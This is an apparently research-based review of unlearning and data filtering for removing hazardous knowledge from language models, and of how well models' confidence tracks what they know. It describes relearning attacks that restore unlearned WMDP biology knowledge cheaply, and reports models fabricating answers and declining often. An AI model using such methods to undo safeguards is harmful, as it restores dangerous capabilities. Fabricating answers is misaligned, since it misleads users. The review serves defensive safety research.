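The recovery rate is 144/160, or 90%. But a model that never learned the dates would score 60/160, or 38%, so even perfect removal wouldn't bring the rate to zero. Guessing is expected to produce 50 correct answers, so the unlearned model regained (144 − 50)/(160 − 50), or 85%, of the original model's advantage over guessing. If the researchers had retrained it on all 1,000 dates, they couldn't have told from its 144 correct answers where the knowledge came from.

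In the experiments, mostly with Llama 3 8B, T contained 628 facts and V contained 157. The facts came from dates of twentieth-century events, a broad exam and the WMDP questions. Deeb and Roger cut 3,260 WMDP questions to 785 to remove any that might share information. They ran unlearning on plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed by blocking one format.

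The experiments used gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers, at strengths that lowered accuracy on other subjects by at most 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The removed dates came back even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained material to 25%.

Facts the model had recently learned in fine-tuning gave a different result. For random birthdays, the recovery rate stayed high after RMU but was below 35% after the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining, so if the original scored close to 100%, a rate below 35% is about what complete removal would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to erase. They tested only one such set of facts, and the result was sensitive to small changes in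 the data. With an earlier version that contained a few duplicate names, the birthdays did seem to come back.

Many unlearning tests use invented facts taught in this way, so they may make a method look better than it would on knowledge from pretraining. A low recovery rate also doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might not uncover V.

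Later work with real biology questions supports the main result, though the evidence is weaker. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retrained unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested them on 255 others. None of the unlearning methods it evaluated prevented relearning. But the question set still contained related questions of the kind Deeb and Roger had tried to remove, so some of the improvement could come from new learning rather than recovered knowledge.

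### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

A model that fails questions about virology after unlearning may also fail questions about everything else. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies forgetting by whether it damages other abilities and whether relearning reverses it.

| Type of forgetting | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, limited to the target | Worse on the target | Nearly as good as before |
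| Reversible, catastrophic | Worse on everything | Nearly as good as before |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Worse on everything | Still poor |
| Irreversible, limited to the target | Worse on the target | Still worse on the target only |

Developers want the last type, but Xu and colleagues almost always got the first when they made a single unlearning request. In one test on Yi-6B, they combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on other text. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate, and one pass of training on the forget set brought it back to about 77%.

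Long series of unlearning requests, up to 100 in a row, did more damage. At moderate settings, some models became bad at everything and then recovered almost completely. At harsher settings, the damage was permanent. The researchers compared activations before and after unlearning and found that they kept much of their original structure in the models that later recovered. They argue that a small disturbance close to the output can ruin the answers while earlier layers still work. In one case, a model looked as if it had permanently forgotten only the target, but the researchers call this only "seemingly" irreversible.

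Retraining on the forget set can't show whether the model recovered the knowledge or learned it again, a problem that Deeb and Roger's split avoids. In their other, more informative comparison, Xu and colleagues found that retraining on harmless or unrelated data also brought knowledge back, but more slowly.

A rising score may also mean that retraining has repaired a damaged model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) includes one such case, a version of Zephyr-7B that gradient ascent had severely damaged. Relearning raised its target score by about 17 points, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26% to 55%. Most of the larger recoveries in that study were not repairs of this kind. The methods that looked most successful before retraining tended to show the largest recoveries afterwards, so a good result on an ordinary test is a poor guide to how much knowledge a method removed.

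### Which text brings the knowledge back?

Retraining on harmless text can bring back unlearned knowledge. Łucki and colleagues retrained their unlearned models on ten texts from the retain set, and accuracy on the hazardous biology questions rose from 29.9% to 61.6% for RMU and from 29.5% to 52.7% for NPO. They call these texts unrelated, but the texts came from general biology papers, so they covered the same field even though they omitted the hazardous facts.

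In a similar experiment, Dang and colleagues tested variants of RMU on two models with seven billion parameters. Retraining on a small number of texts from the forget set, or on harmless texts from the same field, restored the knowledge, but retraining on Wikipedia articles didn't. This may be partly because they had used Wikipedia text as the retain set during unlearning. The unlearned model already processed such text almost exactly as the original model did, so further training on it would have changed little.

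The retraining text doesn't have to be about the missing facts, though. Dang and colleagues made models unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, which lowered one model's biology score from 63.9% to 26.8%. Retraining on just five cybersecurity texts raised it to 58.1%. Those texts don't teach biology, so the retraining must have weakened a suppression that covered both subjects. In a variant that pushed activations towards a direction associated with truthful answers, the same five texts raised the biology score only from 29.7% to 34.3%. The choice of direction evidently affects how easily retraining undoes the suppression.

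When a model has unlearned through methods that raise the loss, the form of the text used in later training may matter more than its subject for restoring knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier finding that related text restores the most knowledge. The earlier comparison had used more training updates for related texts than for the others. With equal numbers of updates, most of the advantage disappeared, and on questions about Harry Potter even Latin filler text worked about as well as descriptions of the characters. Their score counts words shared with the original answers, so a model could score somewhat higher by recovering an answer's form without its content.

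Their second experiment made a model forget the names of ten invented authors and used a stricter criterion for recovery, counting a name only if the model wrote it in full. Some retraining texts asked other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Others asked for the names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first kind recovered nothing, but a few updates on the second kind brought the names back. This would make sense if unlearning had taught the model to avoid completing sentences of the form "The author's full name is…" rather than erasing what it knew about Al-Kuwaiti.

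These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Dang and colleagues. RMU changes what happens when activations indicate a certain subject, so text on that subject may be best at reversing it. Gradient ascent and NPO make particular wordings improbable, so similar wordings may reverse them. No experiment compares these two kinds of method closely enough to confirm this.

A name can return even when the retraining text neither contains it nor trains the model to give that kind of answer. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to unlearn the Harry Potter novels, then retrained it on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning and "Hermione Granger" after retraining. Retraining recovered the name in over 70%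 of attempts when unlearning had been brief, and less often the longer unlearning had lasted.

### Suppression, distance and shared structure

One explanation for fast relearning is that unlearning suppresses knowledge, so the model retains an association but something prevents it from using it. The experiments with frozen layers and altered activations support this explanation very strongly. The suppression is not limited to the output, since RMU starts to disturb the model at about a quarter of its depth. It may depend on few parameters. When Łucki and colleagues switched off the 0.9% of weights that seemed most responsible for it in the RMU model, accuracy rose to 54.0%.

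A second explanation is that unlearning moves the parameters only a short distance, so retraining doesn't have to move them far to bring the knowledge back. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2025 that moving a model further from its original weights would make relearning harder. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that longer unlearning is harder to reverse. But distance is a crude measure, since adding random noise also moves the weights a long way and mostly ruins the model.

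*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) shows that larger weight changes do not always make unlearning harder to reverse. In Llama 3.2 3B, NPO moved the weights by 1.5 units, and a method that deletes selected neurons moved them by 192. Yet relearning raised the score for reproducing removed text by 0.11 on average after NPO and by 0.20 after the deletion. The direction of a change therefore matters as well as its size. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes a similar point about RMU, whose changes lie largely along the directions in which activations vary most, where further training can easily reverse them.

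The third explanation is that the target knowledge shares structure with knowledge the model keeps. A short calculation in *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) describes what this means for training. If one small update with learning rate η lowers the loss on harmless text, L_r, the loss on the forget set, L_f, changes by approximately

ΔL_f ≈ −η · (∇L_f · ∇L_r)

The product in brackets compares the two gradients. If they point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive, and training on harmless text also makes the forgotten text more probable. If they are at right angles, the probability of the forgotten text doesn't change. Yoon and colleagues measured gradients in their unlearned model and found that questions of the same form as the forgotten ones produced updates that aligned well with the gradient for the forgotten questions.

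Chen, Hsieh and colleagues looked at the changes made by unlearning instead of at gradients. Each weight in a layer multiplies one input, and its gradient is proportional to that input. If the input is zero on all harmless text, training on harmless text can't change the weight, so any change that unlearning made to it will survive. Such training can reverse changes to weights whose inputs are constantly active on harmless text.

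They turned this into a score that needs no retraining. For each weight W_ij, they compare how active its input is on forget text, x_f, and on retain text, x_r:

F_ij = |W_ij| · x_f / x_r  and  R_ij = |W_ij| · x_r / x_f

The first number is large for weights that matter mainly for the target knowledge, the second for weights that matter mainly for the rest. If D contains the squares of all the changes made by unlearning, then

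score = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where cos measures how similar two patterns are. A high score means that unlearning changed mostly the weights specific to the target. Across 30 unlearned models, the score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that relearning brought back, compared with −0.36 for distance. When the researchers left out their own unlearning method, which they had designed to score well, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

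This is decent but limited evidence that shared weights make relearning easier. The score clearly separates methods that delete a few selected weights from methods that change nearly all of them slightly, but it hardly distinguishes methods of the second kind, such as RMU and NPO, from one another. It predicts how much knowledge comes back but not how quickly. The correlations also come from small models and recently taught facts about invented authors, and such facts may be easier to erase.

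These explanations are mostly compatible. Suppression explains why the knowledge is still in the model, and shared structure explains why training on harmless text can bring it back. Distance probably affects how much training this takes, but only among changes of a similar kind. None of these explanations means that the knowledge must return quickly. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that after unlearning with one method, JensUn++, retraining a three-billion-parameter model on harmless text didn't bring the knowledge back.

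### Savings in people and neural networks

Psychologists have long known that forgotten material can leave a trace. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and learned them again. The second time took less work, and he called the difference savings:

savings = (effort to learn − effort to relearn) / effort to learn

After a day, he saved about a third of the original effort. A test of recitation would have suggested that the list was gone.

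Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut found a similar effect in artificial networks in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987). They trained a small network on a set of associations and then on new material, which "blurred" the old set. When they retrained it on only some of the old associations, the others improved too. The new learning had moved the weights away from values that suited the whole set, so retraining on some of the associations tended to move them back towards values that suited the rest. Hinton and Plaut also proposed giving each connection a second, fast-changing weight that could temporarily cancel the blur and then fade.

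Almost forty years before Deeb and Roger's test, Hinton and Plaut also retrained a network on part of what it had forgotten and tested it on the rest. Their network forgot because it learned something else, as language models do in ordinary pretraining, whereas unlearning targets the material on purpose. Even though it is deliberate, unlearning may be especially easy to reverse if it treats all the target facts alike, because a correction for one fact then works for all of them.

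Savings would also make relearning times easier to interpret. If hazardous knowledge returns after 50 updates, that number means little without a comparison to an otherwise identical model that never had the knowledge. If the comparison model needs 500 updates, the savings are 90%, and the unlearned model must have kept a great deal of the knowledge. If it needs only 60, the savings are 17%, and most of what looks like recovery is ordinary learning. Models trained on filtered data can serve as the comparison.

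## Which kinds of removal resist retraining?

Filtering resists retraining better than unlearning does, because a filtered model has to learn the missing facts, while an unlearned model mostly has to stop suppressing facts it still stores. In small models, two other methods resist retraining almost as well as filtering: confining the target knowledge to a removable part of the network during pretraining, and training a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one. None of these methods can stop someone who has the right text from training the model on it.

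### How to measure resistance

Resistance is the amount of text and computation needed to restore a model's performance on the target subject to that of the same model trained on unfiltered data. The number of updates alone is a poor measure, because one update may cover a single example or more than a hundred. O'Brien and colleagues compared the largest retraining runs in ten earlier papers. The run with the most updates had 3,000, each covering one example. Another had only 500, but each covered up to 128 examples, so the run could cover about twenty times as much text.

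A model's relearning speed should again be compared with the learning speed of a model that never had the knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) calls this second model an oracle. A model that relearns more slowly than the oracle learns has probably become worse at learning in general.

### Relearning biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues made this comparison with models of 254 million parameters. They retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology articles and other Wikipedia text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered baseline did. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on target text, needed 50 updates and 13 million tokens of biology. A model pretrained without the biology articles needed 325 updates and 85 million tokens. A model whose filter had also removed medicine,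 chemistry and environmental science needed 350 updates and 92 million tokens, as did a model trained with gradient masking.

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The filtered models therefore needed roughly two thirds as much biology text as the baseline had read in the first place, which amounts to teaching them the subject again. The unlearned model needed less than a tenth. Measured as savings against the model trained without biology articles, it avoided 85% of the effort:

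(325 − 50) / 325 ≈ 0.85

Gradient masking produced no savings. But it had also made the model slightly worse at predicting other text, which could slow relearning for reasons unrelated to biology. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training some filtered models early, when they predicted other text as poorly as the gradient-masked model did, and then retrained them. In the later part of retraining, the gradient-masked model followed the same path as one of these models. This suggests that gradient masking resisted retraining about as well as filtering did.

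### Relearning medicine in larger models

Rathi and Radford ran a similar test with medicine as the target and models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the training settings that brought it back to the baseline fastest. At the largest size, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to return to the baseline. The model trained with loss masking, which lets a model read medical words but not learn to predict them, needed 3 times as many, and the model trained with the words removed needed 13 times as many.

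Before retraining, the RMU model had the highest loss on medical text, about 10.7, which was roughly three times that of the token-removal model. Guessing at random among the vocabulary's 100,000 or so tokens would give a loss of about 11.5. Yet the RMU model's loss fell steeply within a couple of updates, while the filtered models improved gradually. A very high loss after unlearning is therefore not evidence that the knowledge will be hard to restore.

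Document filtering did much worse here than in the Wikipedia experiment, where retraining took more than six times as much text after document filtering as after RMU. One likely reason is that most of the web documents contained some medical words, so the document-filtered model had already learned a fair amount of medicine.

The test may also have been too easy to pass. The models had learned from educational web pages, but the retraining and test text both came from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Retraining can therefore improve a model's predictions by teaching it the style of research articles, even if it still knows less medicine than the baseline. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by giving the original model the same retraining. The problem should matter less in the Wikipedia experiment, because the baseline had already trained on text in the same style.

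### Why larger models need relatively less retraining

With every method, the retraining needed to reach the baseline shrank as a proportion of pretraining compute when models grew. Part of this decline is simple arithmetic. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters N multiplied by the number of tokens, so for a model that reads D tokens in pretraining and d tokens in retraining,

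retraining share = (6 × N × d) / (6 × N × D) = d / D

Rathi and Radford increased the amount of pretraining text (D) in proportion to model size, so D grew about thirtyfold between their smallest and largest models. If every model had needed the same amount of retraining text (d), the share d/D would have fallen by the same factor, even though the larger models would have been no easier to retrain. Larger models probably also learn more from each exposure, which would reduce d itself. The published comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

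The share fell fastest for RMU. This makes sense if undoing a suppression takes about the same small correction no matter how much knowledge was suppressed. A larger filtered model, by contrast, has to catch up with a baseline that knows more. If the trend continues, filtering should have a larger advantage over unlearning in frontier models than in these experiments, but even filtering would then add only a small amount to the cost of pretraining.

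### The longest test

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their 6.9-billion-parameter models for about 10,000 updates on the biology papers from the WMDP collection, a total of 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout and were more than ten times as resistant as existing safeguards applied after pretraining. In the earlier work they reviewed, a few hundred updates or fewer consistently undid such safeguards.

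The result is impressive, but retraining had little knowledge to restore. Before retraining, the unfiltered model outscored the filtered ones by only about 8 to 12 percentage points on the two stricter sets of WMDP questions. A stronger baseline would have more of this knowledge, and nobody has run a public test this long on a filtered model near the frontier.

Retraining on harmless text gives clearer evidence that the filtered models had no hidden knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure with Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change.

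When a test altered activations directly instead of retraining the model, filtered models did worse on multiple-choice questions than models protected by circuit breaking with adversarial training. This training disturbs a model's activations to bring out hidden knowledge, then trains the model against the result. Filtering did better when the model rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the altered activations mainly helped the model exploit patterns in the answer options. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this kind of tampering but did little to help it resist retraining.

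Filtering does not make every kind of behaviour hard to restore, though. In a separate experiment, the researchers retrained two models of 1.7 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests. One model, which another group had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, resisted only slightly better than the unfiltered one. The result fits the researchers' view that filtering suits facts better than behaviour.

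### Copying a model without its hidden knowledge

A developer who already has an unfiltered model might prefer removing knowledge from it to filtering the data and training a new model. Lee and colleagues found a way to remove knowledge with distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher" model.

They first showed that changing a model's outputs isn't enough to make removal resist retraining. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to be removed. They trained another model, the oracle, on only the English half. They then trained two students to copy the oracle, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random parameters. Both students matched the oracle's outputs almost perfectly on both English and Korean text.

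When the researchers retrained both students on Korean, the former bilingual model relearned it much faster than the student that had started from random parameters, which learned at about the oracle's pace. A similar arithmetic experiment that targeted multiplication and division had the same result. An unlearning method could therefore produce exactly the right outputs and still leave knowledge in the parameters.

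Starting from random parameters helps because the student can learn only from the training text and the teacher's predictions. Suppose a teacher has unlearned Zorgon's name. Its parameters may still connect him with political reform on Mars, but if its predictions no longer favour his name, training on them doesn't teach the student that connection. The bilingual model already had Korean in its parameters, so it could copy the oracle by suppressing that knowledge.

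Developers don't normally have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues tried ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They used gradient difference, RMU and a method that pushes a model's predictions on target text towards equal probabilities for every token. Each student was considerably harder to retrain than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as hard as a model trained on filtered data.

The quality of the teacher matters because the student copies any target knowledge that still shows in the teacher's outputs. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems correctly, compared with 1.3% for the teacher trained towards equal probabilities, and it had lost more of its skill at addition and subtraction. Distillation also improved resistance to retraining less for RMU. Real unlearned models often leak much more than the RMU teacher did. Many can still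 answer indirect questions about the facts they were meant to forget, and a student could learn those answers too.

The method needs far fewer labels than filtering, which requires classifying every document in the training data. The unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of that data. The distillation text needs no labels, and it can include documents about the target subject as long as the teacher's predictions on them are uninformative.

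### What distillation costs

Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and uses distillation to repair it. If θ stands for the parameters of the unlearned model and N for random values like those of a new model, the student starts from

θ_student = (1 − α) × θ + α × β × N

where α sets the amount of damage and β the strength of the noise. With α at 0, the student is identical to the unlearned model. With both at 1, it is a new, random model. In between, the damage affects hidden knowledge and useful knowledge alike, but the repair restores only what the teacher's outputs reveal. More damage makes the removed knowledge harder to relearn, but it also takes more computation to repair.

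At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computation. That figure excludes the computation used to train the original model. For a developer starting from nothing, filtering would take less computation if the labels were good enough. But many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and applying unlearning to the large model first would add little computation.

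Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also made unlearning more robust on the WMDP questions. However, O'Brien and colleagues note that the distillation experiments used models with at most 500 million parameters and retrained them for at most 500 updates. Korean also made up half of the training data in the language experiment, so removing it is a poor test of removing a few rare facts.

### The results side by side

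The results in the table are comparable only within each study, because the four teams used different subjects, model sizes and retraining text. The third study used test questions, while the other three measured how well models predict text. R is the number of tokens the RMU model needed in the medical experiment.

| Study | Removal method | Model size | Retraining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
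| Shilov and colleagues | RMU | 254 million | 13 million tokens of biology | Reached the baseline |
| | Filtering biology articles | 254 million | 85 million | Reached the baseline |
| | Filtering related subjects too | 254 million | 92 million | Reached the baseline |
| | Gradient masking | 254 million | 92 million | Reached the baseline |
| Rathi and Radford | RMU | 1.8 billion | R | Reached the baseline |
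| | Document filtering | 1.8 billion | 1.5 × R | Reached the baseline |
| | Loss masking | 1.8 billion | 3 × R | Reached the baseline |
| | Token removal | 1.8 billion | 13 × R | Reached the baseline |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Document filtering | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | Resisted throughout |
| | Circuit breaking | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | Much less resistant than filtering |
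| Lee and colleagues | Unlearning only | 100 million | 500 updates on Korean | Relearned quickly |
| | Unlearning, then distillation | 100 million | 500 updates on Korean | Relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost at the pace of a filtered model |

In each study, the models that best resisted retraining had either never stored the target knowledge or lost the parameters that stored it. The teams chose very different targets, so their agreement is more convincing than any single number.

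### What removal can't prevent

Even a perfectly filtered model can still learn what was filtered out. The model trained without biology articles caught up once it was trained on enough biology, and no removal method can resist retraining better than this unless it also makes the model harder to teach. Some researchers have tried to build in this resistance, with limited success. O'Brien and colleagues left one prominent method, TAR, out of their tests partly because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

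The protection is therefore worth roughly

cost of restoring knowledge = cost of obtaining the text + cost of training on it

The second part is small. The 10,000-update retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours. Pretraining one of the models took about 15,600 processor-hours. If a processor rents for $3 an hour, the retraining costs about $100.

The text may cost far more than the computation. O'Brien and colleagues think a good collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars, which would be hundreds of times as much. But the cost depends heavily on the subject. The need to obtain text offers little protection when that text is already public and easy to recognise, but unpublished results could be very hard to get at any price.

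Filtering also collects in one place the documents that someone would need to reverse its effect. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but withheld the removed text. Any developer that filters its data has to store the removed documents securely or delete them.

Rathi and Radford propose retraining a filtered model for approved users, and they expect that this retraining would still be quite expensive for an attacker. It would probably be more expensive for an attacker than for the developer partly because the developer has the removed text, so the difference would shrink if that text leaked.

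Someone with only a few relevant documents may not need to retrain a filtered model, because they can put the documents in its prompt. Resistance to retraining matters more when the missing knowledge fills thousands of papers, too many to include with each question. Even then, it protects against misuse only if people can't download an equally capable unfiltered model.

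## Does a model's sense of knowing track what it has seen?

A model's sense of knowing tracks its training only loosely. Language models have internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and these signals influence whether a model answers or declines. But the signals respond mainly to the person or thing in the question, and a name can be familiar even if the model never learned the fact being asked about. A model's stated confidence is even less reliable. This is a particular problem for filtered models, which may see the names of many viruses and chemicals in harmless text but never the hazardous details.

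### Familiarity and knowledge

Suppose a famous footballer appears in a million training documents, and three of them name his grandmother. When a user asks for her name, four quantities matter (the numbers are invented):

- The model has had three exposures to the fact.
- It is very familiar with the footballer.
- It gives the correct name a probability of perhaps 2%.
- It states a confidence of perhaps 80%, because the footballer's name is so familiar.

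If the user instead gives the grandmother's name and asks for her famous grandson, the model is more likely to decline because the name in the question is obscure. It does so even though it has seen the fact in the same three documents.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The table shows three imaginary models. Each one states 60% confidence on 100 questions and 90% confidence on another 100.

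| Model | Correct at 60% confidence | Correct at 90% confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Overconfident | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.65 |
| Inverted | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.35 |

The last column measures ranking instead of calibration. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that confidence is useless for telling right from wrong. The overconfident model has 90 correct and 110 wrong answers, which makes 9,900 pairs. In 60 × 70 = 4,200 of them the correct answer has the higher confidence, and 4,500 are ties, so

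AUC = (4,200 + 4,500 / 2) / 9,900 ≈ 0.65

The overconfident model ranks its answers almost as well as the calibrated one. A developer who knew the overconfident model's record could read its "90%" as 60% and its "60%" as 30%. Even the inverted model would be informative if it were inverted in the same way on every kind of question, but a developer couldn't rely on that.

### Stated confidence on difficult questions

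In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured calibration with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that each have one clear answer, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. They built on work by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who had models give the probability that a statement was true and found that calibration improved with training compute.

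Models could answer a SimpleQA question or decline it. The table shows what five of them did.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% |

GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku answered similarly few questions correctly, but GPT-4o mini almost never declined to answer, while Claude 3 Haiku declined three quarters of the questions. Claude 3 Haiku was still wrong about four out of five times when it did answer, so a model that declines often doesn't necessarily decline the right questions.

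The researchers also asked four OpenAI models for a best guess and a percentage showing their confidence in it. Answers given with higher confidence were right more often, but accuracy was well below the stated confidence. The researchers then asked each question 100 times and checked how often the most common answer came up. This frequency matched accuracy more closely. For o1-preview, an answer that came up in 70% of attempts was right roughly 70% of the time. How often a model repeats an answer can therefore be a better guide to what it knows than its stated confidence.

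Part of the overconfidence may come from how the questions were selected. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 75% confidence and gets 75 right, and the writers then discard 50 of the questions it got right. It is now right on only 25 of the remaining 50, so it looks overconfident even though the model hasn't changed. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because on the same questions, how often o1-preview repeated an answer still matched how often that answer was right.

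All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are history and don't describe current systems.

### Common and rare facts

*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to the footballer example, using 1,513 facts about celebrities and their parents. The models answered two questions about each fact, one that named the celebrity and asked for a parent, and one that named the parent, who is usually less well known, and asked for a child. They had to add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. The test used only two versions of GPT-3.5 because two open models often refused to answer questions containing names. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's published rates.

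| Model and question | Correct overall | Answered "certain" | Correct when "certain" | Correct when "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, find the parent | 58% | 77% | 63% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, find the child | 13% | 44% | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, find the parent | 55% | 64% | 65% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, find the child | 15% | 40% | 35% | 3% |

Ni and colleagues conclude that models judge their own limits better on less common questions. They base this on how often a model's certainty matched its correctness. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two matched 62% of the time on questions asking for the parent and 68% on questions asking for the child. But the comparison is misleading, because a model that always answered "uncertain" would have scored 87% on the questions asking for the child.

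In the table, when the name in the question was obscure, the models' doubt was almost always justified, but about two thirds of their "certain" answers were wrong. When the name was famous, they answered "certain" far more often, and the label was less useful for predicting whether the answer was right.

The researchers also calculated confidence from the average log probability of the tokens in each answer, and counted answers above a threshold as confident. This measure generally predicted correctness better than the models' own words did. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, only 7% of the answers to the harder questions counted as confident, and 61% of those were correct. But the best threshold varied a lot between sets of questions, so a developer needs a sample of similar questions with known answers to set it.

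The models' stated certainty often disagreed with their token probabilities. Across individual questions, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.13 to 0.38, where 1 would mean complete agreement. A model's stated certainty therefore leaves out much of what its probabilities reveal about its knowledge.

### Does confidence ever point the wrong way?

Mason and Anand (2026) report in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that stated confidence is inverted, with models most confident when they make something up. In four families of small models (four to eight billion parameters), they found an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36, about the same as for the inverted model in the imaginary example.

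This seems to contradict SimpleQA, where confidence was too high but still rose with accuracy, but the two sets of questions were very different. Every SimpleQA question has a real answer, usually an obscure one. Mason and Anand describe a set of 200 questions. Half are mostly easy facts, such as the capital of France, and the other half have no answer because they concern invented people, events that never happened, made-up citations or the future. A model could rank its answers to real questions fairly well by confidence and still respond confidently to a plausible question about a disease that doesn't exist.

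Some of the inversion may come from models correctly and confidently replying that they know of no such disease, rather than inventing an answer. Mason and Anand counted 75.8% of the models' responses as correct, and the correct response to an unanswerable question was a refusal. Even if the models got every real question right, they must have correctly refused about half of the unanswerable ones. If the confidence scores included those refusals, some of the high confidence on unanswerable questions would be justified. The paper doesn't list the scores by model or describe how it collected them in enough detail to rule this out, so the result justifies caution but doesn't establish a pattern.

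Mason and Anand recommend a measure that doesn't depend on the model's own words. At each position, the entropy of the model's predictions is

H = −Σ p · log(p)

where the sum covers every token that could come next. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.757 in the four small models, and between 0.65 and 0.88 in five others, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Most of these models are newer than those in the SimpleQA paper, but the test is also easier, as it doesn't ask whether a model knows a particular obscure fact.

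Entropy failed on citations because a model can very easily invent a reference in a standard format. The paper also contradicts itself on whether invented answers generally have high or low entropy. It notes that entropy can't distinguish a refusal from a confident fact, because a model that has learned to decline produces "I don't know" with low entropy, and that this weakness will grow as models improve.

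The paper supports its experiments with a proof that no model can be honest in every possible world. Take a question about a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. In one world the study exists, and an honest model must report its conclusion with a probability of at least 1 − ε. In another it doesn't, and an honest model must abstain with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the model sees only the question, its probabilities are the same in both worlds, and they would have to add up to

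2 × (1 − ε) > 1 whenever ε < 0.5

which is impossible. The argument is valid, but it holds the model fixed while the world changes. In practice, a world that contains the study would usually also contain text about it, and a model trained on that text would have different parameters. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a sense of knowing that reflects the training data.

### Internal signals for known and unknown names

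There is good evidence that models have an internal signal of whether they know about something. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it in two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an item known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got everything wrong.

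They then used sparse autoencoders, the tool that Rathi and Radford used to label medical words, to split the models' activations at the end of each name into features. For each feature, they calculated

separation = share of known names where it is active − share of unknown names where it is active

A few features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. They worked for all four kinds of item and were clearest in the middle layers. One feature in the smaller Gemma model responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men", but not to "Michael Jordan". The features for unknown names were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. This links the signal to what a model has read, although some of the titles may have appeared in earlier text.

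Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect what a model does. They asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown items and strengthened one feature at a time. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly every question, and could also make it decline to answer about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model decline slightly less often, and it invented details about a nonexistent player. When the researchers changed the weights so that the model could no longer produce the unknown-name signal, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the other two models.

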